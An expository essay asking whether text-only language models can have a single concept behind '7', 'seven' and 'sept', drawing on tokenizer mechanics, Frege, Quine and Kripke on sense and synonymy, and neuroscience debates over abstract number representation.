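# Do language models trained only on text have concepts? Numerals, synonyms and translations as a test

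## What does the claim say, and how does text enter a language model?

"7", "seven", French "sept" and the Roman numeral "VII" are four ways of writing the same number. A person who reads all four knows that *sept œufs* in a French recipe means seven eggs, and that Chapter VII comes after six others. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. It receives the four expressions as different units, each with an identifying number unrelated to seven. Some people conclude that a model with no experience except text has only four labels and cannot have a concept of seven. A concept is, roughly, what a thinker uses to think of a thing, kind or number as such, whatever expression they use for it.

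Whether the conclusion follows depends in part on how such models work, so it helps to trace the four expressions through one.

### From characters to tokens

A neural network computes with numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into pieces called tokens and replaces each one with an integer. A token may be a word, part of a word, a group of digits or a single character.

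Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025), a written version of a lecture by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, demonstrates it on the string "aaabdaaabac". The most frequent pair of adjacent symbols is "aa", so the algorithm adds a new symbol, Z, to the vocabulary and rewrites the string as "ZabdZabac". It then replaces "ab" with Y, which gives "ZYdZYac", and "ZY" with X, which gives "XdXac". The string has shrunk from eleven symbols to five, and the vocabulary has grown from four to seven. A real tokenizer starts from the 256 possible values of a byte and makes many thousands of merges on a large sample of text.

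The method only counts. It consults no dictionary and no number line, and the results can look odd. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI trained on text alone and released in 2019, takes in 127 as one token and 677 as two. *Estimating Numbers without Regression*, a paper on how models represent quantities, gives the example of a tokenizer that splits 799 into "79" and "9", so that the number shares no token with 800, its neighbour. French words fare worse than English ones, because the tokenizer's sample contained less French. University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026), a teaching page, shows GPT-4's tokenizer cutting *voudrais* ("would like") into "v", "oud" and "rais". An English request for a train ticket takes 13 tokens there and its French translation 19. With GPT-5's tokenizer, whose vocabulary is twice as large at 200,019 tokens, the French version takes 15. (GPT-4 and GPT-5 also accept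 images, which makes no difference to how they split text.)

A tokenizer might assign 4106 to "7", 31870 to "seven" and 902 to "sept", and split "VII" into "V" and "II", numbered 53 and 2873 (the numbers are invented). These integers only identify the tokens. A developer could shuffle them before training and the model would learn just as well, because the network does no arithmetic on them.

### From tokens to predictions

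The model uses the integer to look up a row in a table. Each token in the vocabulary has one row, a list of numbers called its embedding, which the network uses in its computations. In GPT-2 the table has 50,257 rows. The rows start out random, and training then adjusts them. *MicroGPT Visualized*, a guide to building a miniature model, starts with 16 random numbers for each of 27 tokens. Before training, the row for "7" is therefore no closer to the row for "seven" than to the row for "umbrella", except by chance.

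The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, or blocks. According to a teaching notebook from Tufts University, each layer contains an attention step and a feed-forward step, with normalisation to keep the numbers in range, and larger models often differ from smaller ones mainly in having more layers. The attention step adds information from earlier positions in the text to the vector at each position. The feed-forward step then transforms each position's vector separately. A position's internal state is its vector after a given layer.

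Attention matters for the question about concepts because it lets a token's representation change with its context. If the tokenizer uses the same token for "sept" in *il y a sept jours* ("there are seven days") and in the English note "due 14 sept", the model looks up the same row for both. After a layer or two the states can differ a great deal, because attention has mixed in information from French words in one case and from a date in the other.

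After its last layer, the model turns the final internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. During training, a program computes an error, usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. If the text is "there are seven days in a week" and the model gave "week" a probability of 0.01, the error is about 4.6. If the probability were 0.5, the error would be about 0.7. The training program calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all the weights, including the embeddings, slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

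No step in the procedure specifies that "seven" and "7" name the same number, but the corrections could still give them similar embeddings or internal states.

### What counts as text-only training

Text-only training means training a model on nothing but written text, usually to predict the next token. Text here means anything a tokenizer accepts, including code and arithmetic as well as prose. Karpathy's demonstration puts English, arithmetic, Korean and a short Python program through the same tokenizer.

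So the training data of a text-only model may well include a French–English dictionary with the entry "sept: seven", an invoice that reads "seven (7) days", and a computer program that converts Roman numerals. Translated documents count as text too. *Making AI Meaningful Again* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) discusses Google's Transformer, a translation system whose design later language models adopted. Google's researchers trained it on 36 million pairs of English and French sentences. These are only text, but the pairing provides a lot of information about which expressions go together. Anyone testing what a model can learn from text therefore has to specify the text. A model trained only on English prose without glossaries gets much less of this information than one trained on the web.

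Many current systems learn from more than text. Some also learn from images, so the word "seven" may appear beside a photograph of seven eggs. Others go through reinforcement learning, in which a program or a person scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A checker that runs the model's code, for instance, provides information that was not in the model's training text. If such a system treats "7" and "seven" alike, that alone does not show that text was enough. GPT-2 and its successor GPT-3 are clearer test cases, though they are old.

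### Three claims that people run together

The argument from "7", "seven" and "sept" contains at least three claims:

- (a) The expressions reach the model as distinct inputs.
- (b) They stay distinct in the model's internal processing.
- (c) The model therefore has no concept of seven.

Claim (a) is true by construction. A tokenizer has to turn tokens back into text as well, and it could not do this if "7" and "seven" produced the same tokens. (Older models with a fixed list of whole words did merge some inputs. *Numeracy for Language Models* (2018) describes how they mapped every numeral missing from the list to one and the same unit, so that quite different numbers arrived looking identical. Byte-pair encoding removed that problem.)

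Little can rest on (a), because it holds for nearly everything. In the lecture transcript that Solve It published, Karpathy shows that GPT-2's tokenizer gives different tokens to "egg", "Egg" and "EGG", and says the model has to learn from its data that these are one concept. In *bpe blues*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist found that "Example" is token 17934 after a space and 16281 without one. "Farther" is a single token in the middle of a sentence but three tokens ("F", "art", "her") at the start of a paragraph. The blogger wrote that such variants are "totally different universes" from the model's side, and that the model must connect them word by word. If distinct inputs ruled out a concept of seven, they would also rule out a concept of egg, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from how a tokenizer handles capital letters.

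People also receive "7" and "seven" as distinct inputs. The printed shapes have no part in common, and the spoken word reaches the ear as a pattern of air pressure that resembles neither. Landgrebe and Smith, firm critics of the idea that machines understand language, grant in a footnote that an English sentence is a series of meaningless stimuli to someone who knows no English. People do have some advantages. A reader can see that "egg" and "Egg" share two letters, which cannot be seen from their token numbers, and a child has fingers to count on. These advantages may help a learner connect the expressions, but they do not make "7" and "seven" any less distinct as inputs.

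Claim (b) is an empirical question that (a) does not settle, because different inputs can lead to the same internal result. For example, a simple conversion program reads "VII" and "7" and stores the same value for both. We should not expect a competent model to merge the expressions completely, since it has to distinguish them to write "sept" in a French sentence and "seven" in an English one. The useful question is whether the internal states for the four expressions also have something in common, and whether the model uses it. Experimenters can also deliberately create different inputs with the same meaning by giving a model two unrelated copies of every token.

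Guesses about a model's abilities based only on its tokenizer have a poor record. In the follow-up post *bpe blues +*, nostalgebraist admitted that the token problem had looked "horribly limiting for words", but that GPT had done very well with words, for reasons that were unclear. Knowing that two inputs are identical is not enough either, because the same text can mean different things. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* points out that the digits 911 can be a quantity or just a string of characters, depending on context. It asked models to judge how similar numbers are and found that the models' representations blend the two.

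Research on claim (b) relies heavily on three tools.

*Cosine similarity* measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, and is calculated as cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|). It is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular vectors. A researcher can use it to check whether the state for "seven" is closer to the state for "sept" than to the state for "eight".

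A *probe* is a simple model trained to read a given piece of information, such as the size of a number, from another model's internal states. If a probe trained only on digits also reads the right values from number words, the probed model encodes the two notations in at least partly the same way.

In *activation patching*, researchers copy an internal state from one run of a model into another and record how the output changes. If a state from a French sentence about *sept* objects makes the model answer an English sum as though it contained a seven, then that state has a causal role in the calculation.

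Claim (c) also needs a theory of concepts. If the tools found a shared state for all four expressions, someone who thinks that a concept requires conscious intentions would still deny that the model had one. If they instead found four separate states, each of which supported the right sums and comparisons and led to the others on request, someone who identifies a concept with its part in reasoning might still credit the model with one. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a survey in the journal *Philosophy Compass*, takes the general view that progress on such disputes needs clarity about background philosophical commitments and, in many cases, close attention to experiments. Claim (c) draws its conclusion without either.

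### Versions of the claim in print

The argument from "7", "seven" and "sept" appears to be informal, with no canonical statement in the academic literature. The blog post *LLMs can't count reliably* comes close when it explains models' arithmetic errors by saying that numbers are "just tokens, not meaningful values to them". *Estimating Numbers without Regression* (2023) argues more carefully that handling numbers exactly like words leads to inaccurate representations of them, and so to limited numerical understanding. This is a claim about degree. The paper also reports that changing the tokens so that each stands for a range on the number line is enough to make a language model "numerate". If a different tokenizer can fix the problem, its cause can hardly be that text-trained models are incapable of concepts.

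Philosophers have defended stronger conclusions, though not on the basis of token numbers. In a 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith object that encoding treats a sentence as a series of meaningless signs and discards the relations between its words. The second part of this objection is inaccurate, because the Transformer gives a vector to each token rather than one to the whole sentence, and its attention layers relate the tokens to each other.

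Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, describe the design more accurately and come nearest to the claim about numerals. They accept that a model's parameters can encode relations such as synonymy, but write that the machine "does not understand synonymy". They argue that words mean something because people intend something by them. On their account, writing a sentence down cuts that connection and leaves only traces of it in the arrangement of the symbols, which is what a model fits. Only a human reader can put the meaning back. They therefore hold (c) while conceding much of what a defender of models would say against (b). Their argument also makes the tokenizer irrelevant, because a machine that received all four expressions as a single token would still understand seven no better. The disagreement is then over whether understanding requires intentions and whether,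 as they also claim, no machine could ever have any. Measuring internal states will not settle either question. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* similarly argues that models' outputs have no literal meaning because models lack the right kinds of intentions.

The philosopher Jacob Browning and the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun are often grouped with these critics, but they concede much more. In *AI and the limits of language*, they argue that a system like GPT-3, which learns from language alone, grasps a word through its role in many different sentences, and that learning to predict those sentences brings "some genuine understanding". They call this understanding shallow because language carries only a small part of what people know. For example, a system might explain how to do long division but be unable to do it. Their view allows that a model could connect "7" with "seven", but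 they question how much the connection is worth to a system that has never handled seven of anything. This is a version of the old argument that symbols need contact with the world.

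## What would show that several expressions share one concept?

Anyone who denies that a language model has one concept for "7", "seven" and *sept* needs some idea of what would count as having one. Philosophers have worked on a version of this problem since 1892, when the German logician Gottlob Frege asked how a statement of identity can be informative.

### Frege's puzzle

Greek astronomers called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and a bright object in the morning sky Phosphorus. Both are the planet Venus. "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, but "Hesperus is Phosphorus" had to be discovered by observation. If a name contributed only the thing it names to a sentence's meaning, the two sentences would mean the same thing, and it would be hard to see how only one of them could be informative.

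Frege's solution was to separate two things that people ordinarily call meaning. The *reference* of an expression is the thing it stands for, here the planet Venus. Its *sense* is the way it presents that thing, for instance as a bright object in the evening sky. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" have the same reference but different senses, so a person can understand both names without knowing that they name the same planet. An expression can also have a sense but no reference. We can understand "the largest integer", for example, although there is no largest integer.

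*Frege's theory of sense*, a set of lecture notes, gives a test for the distinction. Two sentences differ in "cognitive significance" if a rational person who understands both could take some attitude, such as belief, to one but not to the other.

Someone who has never learned Roman numerals might accept "the recipe needs 7 eggs" but not "the recipe needs VII eggs". This would not show that the numerals differ in sense, because the person does not understand the second sentence. Someone who knows that V is five, that I is one, and that a smaller numeral after a larger one adds to it can hardly doubt that VII is 7. But a person can know all the rules of the notation and still doubt that MCMXLIV is 1944 until they work it out, so by Frege's test these two numerals differ in sense. Working it out does not give the person a new concept, because they could already think about the number that both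 numerals name. Expressions can therefore differ in sense and still lead to one concept, so requiring a model to treat "7" and "VII" as having exactly the same sense would be too strict.

The condition about understanding causes trouble with synonyms. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications of the Logistic Method*, a man named Jones believes that lawyers are wealthy but not that attorneys are, because he thinks an "attorney" is a law student. He has misunderstood a word, so his case does not show that "lawyer" and "attorney" differ in sense. But it is unclear how much a person must know to understand a word. If understanding "attorney" includes knowing that attorneys are lawyers, nobody who qualifies for the test could reveal a difference. The test is also awkward to apply to a language model, since whether the model understands anything is the point in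 dispute.

### When can two names change places?

If two expressions name the same thing, it seems that replacing one with the other keeps a true sentence true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives the example of Istanbul, which is the same city as Constantinople. Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia. Contexts in which such swaps preserve truth are *transparent*. Arithmetic is mostly transparent, because 7 + 5 = 12 remains true in any notation.

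In *opaque* contexts a swap may turn a truth into a falsehood. Quotation is the clearest case. "Seven" has five letters, but "7" and "sept" do not. Belief reports also seem opaque. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. Frege proposed that a name inside a belief report refers to its usual sense instead of its usual reference. The two names have different senses, so swapping them changes what the report is about.

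### Quine's doubts about synonymy and translation

"Synonym" still needs a definition, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that anyone could supply one. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) considered several ways to explain why "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms. He wanted an explanation to make sense of *analytic* statements, such as "no bachelor is married", which are true because of their meaning alone.

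Quine argued that a dictionary definition reports that two expressions are synonymous but cannot explain why they are. A lexicographer defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" because people already use the two expressions alike. Quine allowed an exception for new symbols that someone introduces purely as abbreviations. Such a symbol means the same as the longer expression because its inventor created it to do so.

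Another suggestion is that two expressions are synonyms if swapping them never turns a truth into a falsehood. Quine allowed exceptions for quotations and fixed phrases such as "bachelor of arts", but objected that the test gives wrong answers in a language that can state only plain facts. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are interchangeable everywhere in such a language, although they differ in meaning.

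A language that contains the word "necessarily" can distinguish "creature with a heart" from "creature with a kidney". "Necessarily, all creatures with a heart are creatures with a heart" is true, but it becomes false if "kidney" replaces the second "heart". "Necessarily, all bachelors are bachelors" stays true if "unmarried men" replaces the second "bachelors". But this test requires a sense of "necessarily" that applies only to analytic statements, and Quine wanted to use synonymy to explain what an analytic statement is. He compared this nearly circular argument to "a closed curve in space".

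Numerals avoid much of this difficulty because the rules of Roman and decimal notation settle that "VII" and "7" name the same number. A researcher can therefore mark a model's answers without a theory of synonymy. Two expressions can still name the same number without having the same meaning. For example, "7" and "the smallest prime greater than 5" are interchangeable in arithmetic but differ in meaning. Quine's example was "9" and "the number of planets", and it took astronomy to discover that both named the same number. (The number of planets has been eight since astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006.) But Quine also wrote that for most purposes agreement in what two terms apply to is "the nearest approximation to synonymy we need care about".

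The philosophers H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied to Quine in 1956 that people who have learned to distinguish truths of meaning from truths of fact largely agree about new examples, which would be surprising if there were no distinction. They also thought it unreasonable to reject an idea because nobody can define it without using closely related ideas. The encyclopedia entry *Quine, Willard van Orman* includes the further objection that logical truth, which Quine accepted, depends on synonymy. For instance, "no unmarried man is married" is a truth of logic only if "married" has the same meaning both times. Quine's argument shows that synonymy is hard to define independently, but people can recognise many things they cannot define.

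In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine extended his doubts to translation. He imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language who hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the natural translation, but "undetached rabbit part" and "momentary stage of a rabbit" fit the same observation. The linguist can ask whether this is the same gavagai as the earlier one, but only after translating "same". The linguist can also keep an odd translation of one word by adjusting the translations of others. Quine concluded that more than one scheme of translation can fit everything the speakers do, and that nothing further makes one of them uniquely right. Similarly, *sept* could be translated as "seven" or "one more than six", since French speakers would use the word in the same circumstances either way.

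Quine applied his thesis of the indeterminacy of translation to all speakers, including people who share a language and even a person interpreting their own past remarks. He did not think it made translation impossible. If indeterminacy ruled out a concept common to "seven" and *sept* in a model, it would also rule one out in a bilingual person.

### Synonyms inside reports of belief

Even if synonymy is a perfectly good notion, synonyms may not be interchangeable everywhere. The American philosopher Benson Mates argued this in 1950. Durand and Rattan (2022) describe the argument as a passing remark in his paper, but it drew replies from several prominent philosophers, including Alonzo Church, Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke. With "lawyer" and "attorney" as the synonyms, it turns on two sentences:

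- Nobody doubts that anyone who believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that lawyers are wealthy.
- Nobody doubts that anyone who believes that lawyers are wealthy also believes that attorneys are wealthy.

The sentence that mentions only lawyers is true, because what follows "doubts that" is trivial. The sentence that also mentions attorneys is false if even one person has the doubt. Some philosophers do have it, even though they know what both words mean, because they think someone like Jones can believe the one thing without the other. Even if they are wrong about Jones, their doubt makes the sentence false, so replacing a word with its synonym has turned a true sentence into a false one.

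Church, an American logician, replied in 1954 that nobody can really have this doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument with an imaginary language that has a single word, "shmoyer", for both lawyers and attorneys. The two sentences have the same translation in this language, so they cannot differ in truth. (Church's own example was "fortnight", for which German has only an expression meaning fourteen days.) He thought that people who seem to doubt that attorneys are lawyers actually doubt a claim about words, that whoever fits the description "is an attorney" also fits the description "is a lawyer".

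Tyler Burge objected in 1978 that doubts about the words and doubts about attorneys are hard to separate, because an English speaker knows that someone fits the description "is an attorney" exactly when that person is an attorney. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this objection because only someone who knows what "attorney" means can make that connection. It also concedes that Church never explained how a person who understands both words could have even the doubt about words. This seems a serious gap, because Mates's doubters understand both words. Unlike Church, Putnam looked for a subtler principle to replace the free exchange of synonyms.

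Because philosophers of language disagree about whether "lawyer" and "attorney" are interchangeable in a report of belief, a model's answer to such a question reveals little about its concepts. Questions about plain statements of fact and quotations make a better test.

### Pierre and London

Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle about Belief*, begins with Tom, a normal speaker of English who accepts "Tully denounced Catiline" and denies "Cicero denounced Catiline" because he does not know that Cicero and Tully were the same man. A follower of Frege can explain this by saying that the names have different senses for Tom. Kripke objects that many people could say of either name only that it belonged to a famous Roman orator. They associate the same description with both names but can still ask whether there was one orator or two.

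His best-known case involves two languages, and Lewis (1981) quotes it at length in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*. Pierre grows up in France and speaks only French. From what he has heard about a famous city he calls Londres, he concludes that it is pretty, and he says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London, where none of his neighbours knows French, and he learns English by talking to them. He calls the city "London", as they do, and agrees that "London is not pretty". He still stands by his French statement, because he assumes that Londres is a different city.

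Pierre's statements in French are good evidence that he believes London is pretty, and his statements in English are equally good evidence that he believes it is not. These beliefs contradict each other, but Pierre could not discover this by logic alone, even if he were a leading logician who would never knowingly accept a contradiction, because he "lacks information, not logical acumen", as Kripke put it.

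Kripke presented the case as a puzzle and offered no solution. The Logic Museum website lists replies from more than three decades. In a 1994 paper on that list, Graeme Forbes argued that the problem concerns only how other people report a confused person's beliefs. According to *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation*, one popular response is that people sometimes do hold contradictory beliefs.

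Lewis described a possible world in which everything Pierre believes is true. Bristol is beautiful there, and the French call it "Londres" after a Sir Ogdred Londer, while London has decayed into slums. Nothing in that world would surprise Pierre, so his state of mind is consistent. Lewis inferred that the words "London is pretty" in a report of Pierre's belief do not give exactly what he believes. He did not claim that this solves the puzzle.

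These philosophers disagree about how to describe Pierre's beliefs, but his abilities are clear. He uses "Londres" as well as other French people do and "London" as well as his English neighbours do, but he has not connected the two names. Although he would deny that Londres is London, it would be a mistake to conclude that he has no concept of the city. Similarly, a single failure of this kind in a model does not prove that it has no concepts.

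McGinn notes in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)* that Pierre could have formed both beliefs without visiting London, by reading one book in French and another in English. Lewis has a version in which the thing Pierre has beliefs about does not exist. In France Pierre hears that *Père Noël* brings presents to all children, and in England he hears that Father Christmas brings them only to good children. He concludes that good children get double shares.

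Two words for the same number are easier to match than two names for the same city. What Pierre hears about Londres barely overlaps with what he hears about London. But anyone who can count in French and English knows that *sept* follows *six* just as "seven" follows "six", and gets matching answers to the same sums in both languages. A person who could do this and still thought *sept* and "seven" were different numbers would be much odder than Pierre. A single failure to match a long Roman numeral with its decimal equivalent shows little. Repeated failures with small numbers would be stronger evidence against a shared concept, especially if the system handled each notation well on its own.

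### Three views of concepts

Whether Pierre has one concept of London or two depends on what a concept is, and philosophers and psychologists have given several accounts.

On *mental-representation* theories, a concept is an item in the mind, something like a word in an inner language. It stands for a thing or kind and combines with other such items to form thoughts. "7", "seven" and *sept* share a concept if the mind uses the same item for all three.

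On *ability* theories, having a concept of seven means having certain abilities, such as picking out groups of seven, telling seven from eight, and drawing the right conclusions from the fact that there are seven of something. The expressions share a concept if a person can use these abilities with any of them.

According to *conceptual-role* theories, a representation is a concept of seven because of its role in reasoning and its relations to other representations, such as those for six and eight. Expressions share a concept to the extent that they play the same role.

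Pierre draws different conclusions from "London" and *Londres*, so on a strict conceptual-role theory he has two concepts. An ability theorist could more easily say that he has one concept but has not recognised all the occasions for using it.

### Four tests

These theories call for different kinds of evidence. Four tests, which can apply to people as well as models, cover most of it.

*Recognition* means saying that two expressions name the same thing. A researcher might ask whether "VII" and *sept* name the same number, and include false pairs such as "VIII" and *sept* to catch a system that always says yes. Passing shows that the system can report the information, but not that it uses it, since a memorised glossary would be enough to pass. A system that fails either lacks the information or cannot report it, but, like Pierre, it may still understand each expression well separately.

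The *substitution* test checks whether a system accepts swaps that keep a sentence true but not swaps that make it false. Given "the train has 7 coaches", a system should accept "the train has seven coaches". Given "'sept' is a French word", it should not accept "'seven' is a French word". Passing both parts suggests that the system distinguishes the number from its names. A system that rejects the sentence about the train has not connected "7" with "seven", or does not use the connection. One that accepts the false sentence about French has connected "sept" with "seven" but does not distinguish the two names. Questions about spelling are less suitable for language models, because the models receive token numbers instead of letters.

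*Transfer* means that what a system learns under one expression is available under the other. A researcher could tell a model that room VII is empty and ask about room 7, or train it on an invented fact in English and ask about it in French. This test is harder to pass by rote, because a memorized glossary would not contain the new fact. Passing shows that the system can use information learned in one wording when asked in another. Failure suggests that the information is tied to the original wording, though the system may know that the two expressions are equivalent and not use that knowledge. Consistency tests on models and some experiments on people test for transfer.

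*Common cause* means that one internal state underlies the system's use of both expressions. Testing for this requires looking inside the system, for example with activation patching. Changing the state should change what the system does with both expressions, and the state should distinguish seven from eight. Similar states for "7" and "seven" are not enough, because both might encode only that the expression names a number. For a mental-representation theorist, passing this test is close to direct evidence of a shared concept. Failing it is less decisive, because the researcher may have looked in the wrong place, and on an ability theory it makes no difference whether one state or several produce the same abilities.

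The results of the four tests can come apart, as some simple examples show:

| Example | Recognition | Substitution | Transfer | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that can only recite a list of equivalent numerals | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Pierre, with "London" and *Londres* | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A clerk who keeps separate French and English files and copies every entry across | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails, if we count the files as the clerk's internal states |
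| A calculator that converts "VII" and "7" to one stored value | Cannot answer | Passes in arithmetic, cannot handle quotation | Passes | Passes |

Pierre does worst, although he knows a lot about London. The calculator passes the tests of transfer and common cause, but few people would say it has a concept of seven.

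## Do people have one concept behind 7, seven and sept?

People who argue that a language model has no concept behind "7", "seven" and *sept* usually assume that humans do have one. An adult who reads English and French knows that the three name the same number. The adult's brain might convert all three into a single representation, or it might keep several connected ones. Psychologists have argued about which it does for more than thirty years.

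### Two models of number processing

The psychologist Michael McCloskey studied patients who had lost some of their ability to handle numbers. Their errors led him to propose that people convert every numeral they read or hear into one abstract code. *A Single-Boundary Accumulator Model of Response Times in an Addition Verification Task* describes how this model handles the sum 3 + 4. A comprehension module for digits converts "3" and "4" into the abstract code. A calculation module finds the answer in the same code, and a production module turns it into "7" or "seven", depending on the task. A different comprehension module converts number words, but the calculation is the same.

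If McCloskey's model is right, people may read some notations more slowly than others, but nothing after reading should depend on the notation. For example, if number words take 100 milliseconds longer to read than digits, people should be 100 milliseconds slower with words on both easy and hard problems. A gap that changed with the difficulty of the problem would be evidence against the model.

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposed an alternative in 1992, the *triple-code model*, with a visual code for strings of digits, a verbal code for number words and a magnitude code for approximate quantity. According to *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy* (2025), a review of cases of brain damage, people use the visual code for multi-digit calculation and the verbal code for counting and recalling facts such as multiplication tables. They use the magnitude code to compare and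 estimate. Dehaene located this code mainly in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain.

The three codes in Dehaene's triple-code model are directly linked to one another. *The cognitive processing of numerical bases* (2025) describes a route between digits and words that bypasses meaning, so a person could read "7" aloud as "seven" without calling up any quantity. In McCloskey's model, "7" and "seven" lead to the same item, which every calculation uses. In Dehaene's, they share only the magnitude code, and someone can recite "seven eights are fifty-six" without using it. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (2025) calls the triple-code model the prevailing theory.

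### Does the parietal cortex ignore notation?

People pick the larger number faster when comparing 8 and 2 than when comparing 8 and 6. This *distance effect* suggests that they compare quantities, not just symbols. *Symbolic representations of infinity* (2024) cites an experiment in which people compared number words more slowly than digits but showed similar distance effects for both, as McCloskey and Dehaene would expect. In brain scans, activity in the intraparietal sulcus also varied similarly with numerical distance for digits and words.

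Cohen Kadosh and Walsh (2009), in *Numerical representation in the parietal lobes*, argued that this evidence was weaker than it looked. They called a representation abstract only if the neurons that code a quantity respond the same way whatever form it is presented in. Much of the support for abstract representation came from experiments that had found no difference between notations, but those experiments may not have been sensitive enough to detect one. One voxel, the smallest unit of a brain scan, contains about 1.25 million neurons, so separate groups of neurons for "7" and "seven" could easily look like one. Most of the experiments also asked people to think about the numbers, which may have prompted them to connect notations that the brain otherwise represents separately.

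Cohen Kadosh and Walsh preferred experiments that measure the brain's automatic responses. One method relies on *adaptation*, the drop in a brain region's response when something repeats. If "eight" after "8" produces the same drop as "8" after "8", the region treats the word and the digit alike. In a 2007 study by Cohen Kadosh and other colleagues, the right intraparietal sulcus adapted only when a digit followed a digit. Adaptation on the left side did not depend on notation.

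They then tested the left side with magnetic pulses, which affect less active neurons more strongly. People watched the digit 7 for 45 seconds and then judged whether pairs of numbers looked the same. The pulses changed their response times for digits, most of all for 7, but not for number words. When people had adapted to a number word instead, the result was reversed. This is some of the best evidence for separate representations, because the pulses interfere with the brain instead of just recording it, although the experiment was unpublished when they described it.

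In a study of the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people whose language has few number words, participants pointed to the place of each number on a line from one dot to ten. Those with more schooling spaced Portuguese number words evenly but crowded the larger numbers together when they heard Mundurucu words or saw dots. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh took this as evidence against an abstract representation, since *quatro* and *ebadipdip* both mean four. But if speakers use the Mundurucu word more loosely than the Portuguese one, the two are not exact translations and the result is much weaker evidence.

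In one of the replies published alongside the article, Dehaene pointed to an experiment with hidden primes, numbers that flash by too quickly for people to notice. People compared a visible number with a standard, and the response in the intraparietal sulcus was weaker when the prime had been the same as the visible number, whether or not the two were in the same notation. People could hardly have chosen to convert a numeral they had not consciously seen. But they were already doing a number task, so the experiment does not show what the brain does when numbers are irrelevant.

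Ganor-Stern suggested that people reach a shared representation more slowly from number words than from digits because they have had less practice with the words. This could produce many of the differences without separate representations. Cantlon and colleagues objected that the definition requires identical responses in identical neurons, which may be impossible for anything to produce. They thought the scans showed processes that were partly shared and partly separate. Piazza and Izard (2009) found the choice between abstract and non-abstract too crude to guide research. Another reply, *Abstract or not abstract?* (2009), treats abstractness as a matter of degree.

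Some commentators raised problems for both camps. Orban (2009), in *The discussion of methodological limitations in number representation studies is incomplete*, wrote that Cohen Kadosh and Walsh had grossly underestimated the limits of adaptation studies, which Dehaene also relied on. Freeman and Kozma denied that brain activity patterns are representations, because the pattern for the same stimulus changes with context and experience. A language model would have no representations by that standard either, since its internal states also depend on context.

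Dale Cohen, a psychologist who sided with Cohen Kadosh and Walsh, added that most college students could put decimals in order but made mistakes when comparing decimals with relative frequencies. If they had automatically converted both into one code, the comparison should have been easy.

In their response, *Non-abstract numerical representations in the IPS*, Cohen Kadosh and Walsh again concluded that people's default representations of number are not abstract. *Linguistic experiential priors account for notation-dependent numerical representations* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus. Partial sharing seems to fit the results best, because the effects of the hidden primes are hard to explain if the notations have nothing in common, and those of the magnetic pulses are hard to explain if the brain treats the notations identically.

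### Neurons for dots and digits

Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018), in *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, used electrodes to record from 585 individual neurons in nine neurosurgical patients while the patients did simple addition and subtraction. The neurons were in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. The numbers in the problems ranged from 1 to 5 and appeared as digits in half the trials and as groups of dots in the other half.

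The activity of 92 neurons (16%) depended on the number of dots, and that of 16 (3%) depended on the digit. Six neurons were in both groups, and four of these preferred the same number in both formats. A neuron that preferred three dots also responded somewhat to two or four, while neurons for digits distinguished more sharply between neighbouring numbers. A program that identified the number from the activity of the selective neurons was right 66% of the time for dots and 39% for digits, compared with 20% for guessing.

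According to the paper's summary, distinct groups of neurons represented dots or digits but not both, which is a little too strong. The six neurons that represented both are a small part of the 92 for dots, but they are more than a third of the 16 for digits, and about twice as many as chance would produce. With so few cells, the size of the overlap is uncertain. The patients also didn't see any number words. A dot pattern shows a quantity directly, while "7" and "seven" are both symbols that people have to learn, so the digit and the word might share more neurons than dots and digits do.

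Later work on dots and digits is also mixed. Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2024) found neurons for zero, which responded to either the empty set or the numeral, according to their abstract as quoted by Neuroscience News. But Cai, Hofstetter and Dumoulin (2023), in *Nonsymbolic Numerosity Maps at the Occipitotemporal Cortex Respond to Symbolic Numbers*, scanned seven people and found that areas tuned to numbers of dots also responded to digits. *A cortical semantic map integrates fractions and integers in the human brain* (2026) describes a parietal region where small patches of tissue respond most strongly to particular magnitudes, whether the numbers are integers or fractions.

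### One meaning in two languages

The best-known model of the bilingual vocabulary is the *revised hierarchical model*, which Judith Kroll and Erika Stewart proposed in 1994. *Are Translation Equivalents Always Activated When Bilinguals Perform a Task* explains that the model has a separate store of words for each language and one conceptual system shared by both. In this model, an English speaker who has just begun French reaches the meaning of *sept* through "seven", because the link between *sept* and the concept is still weak. With practice, this link grows stronger and the speaker no longer needs to go through "seven".

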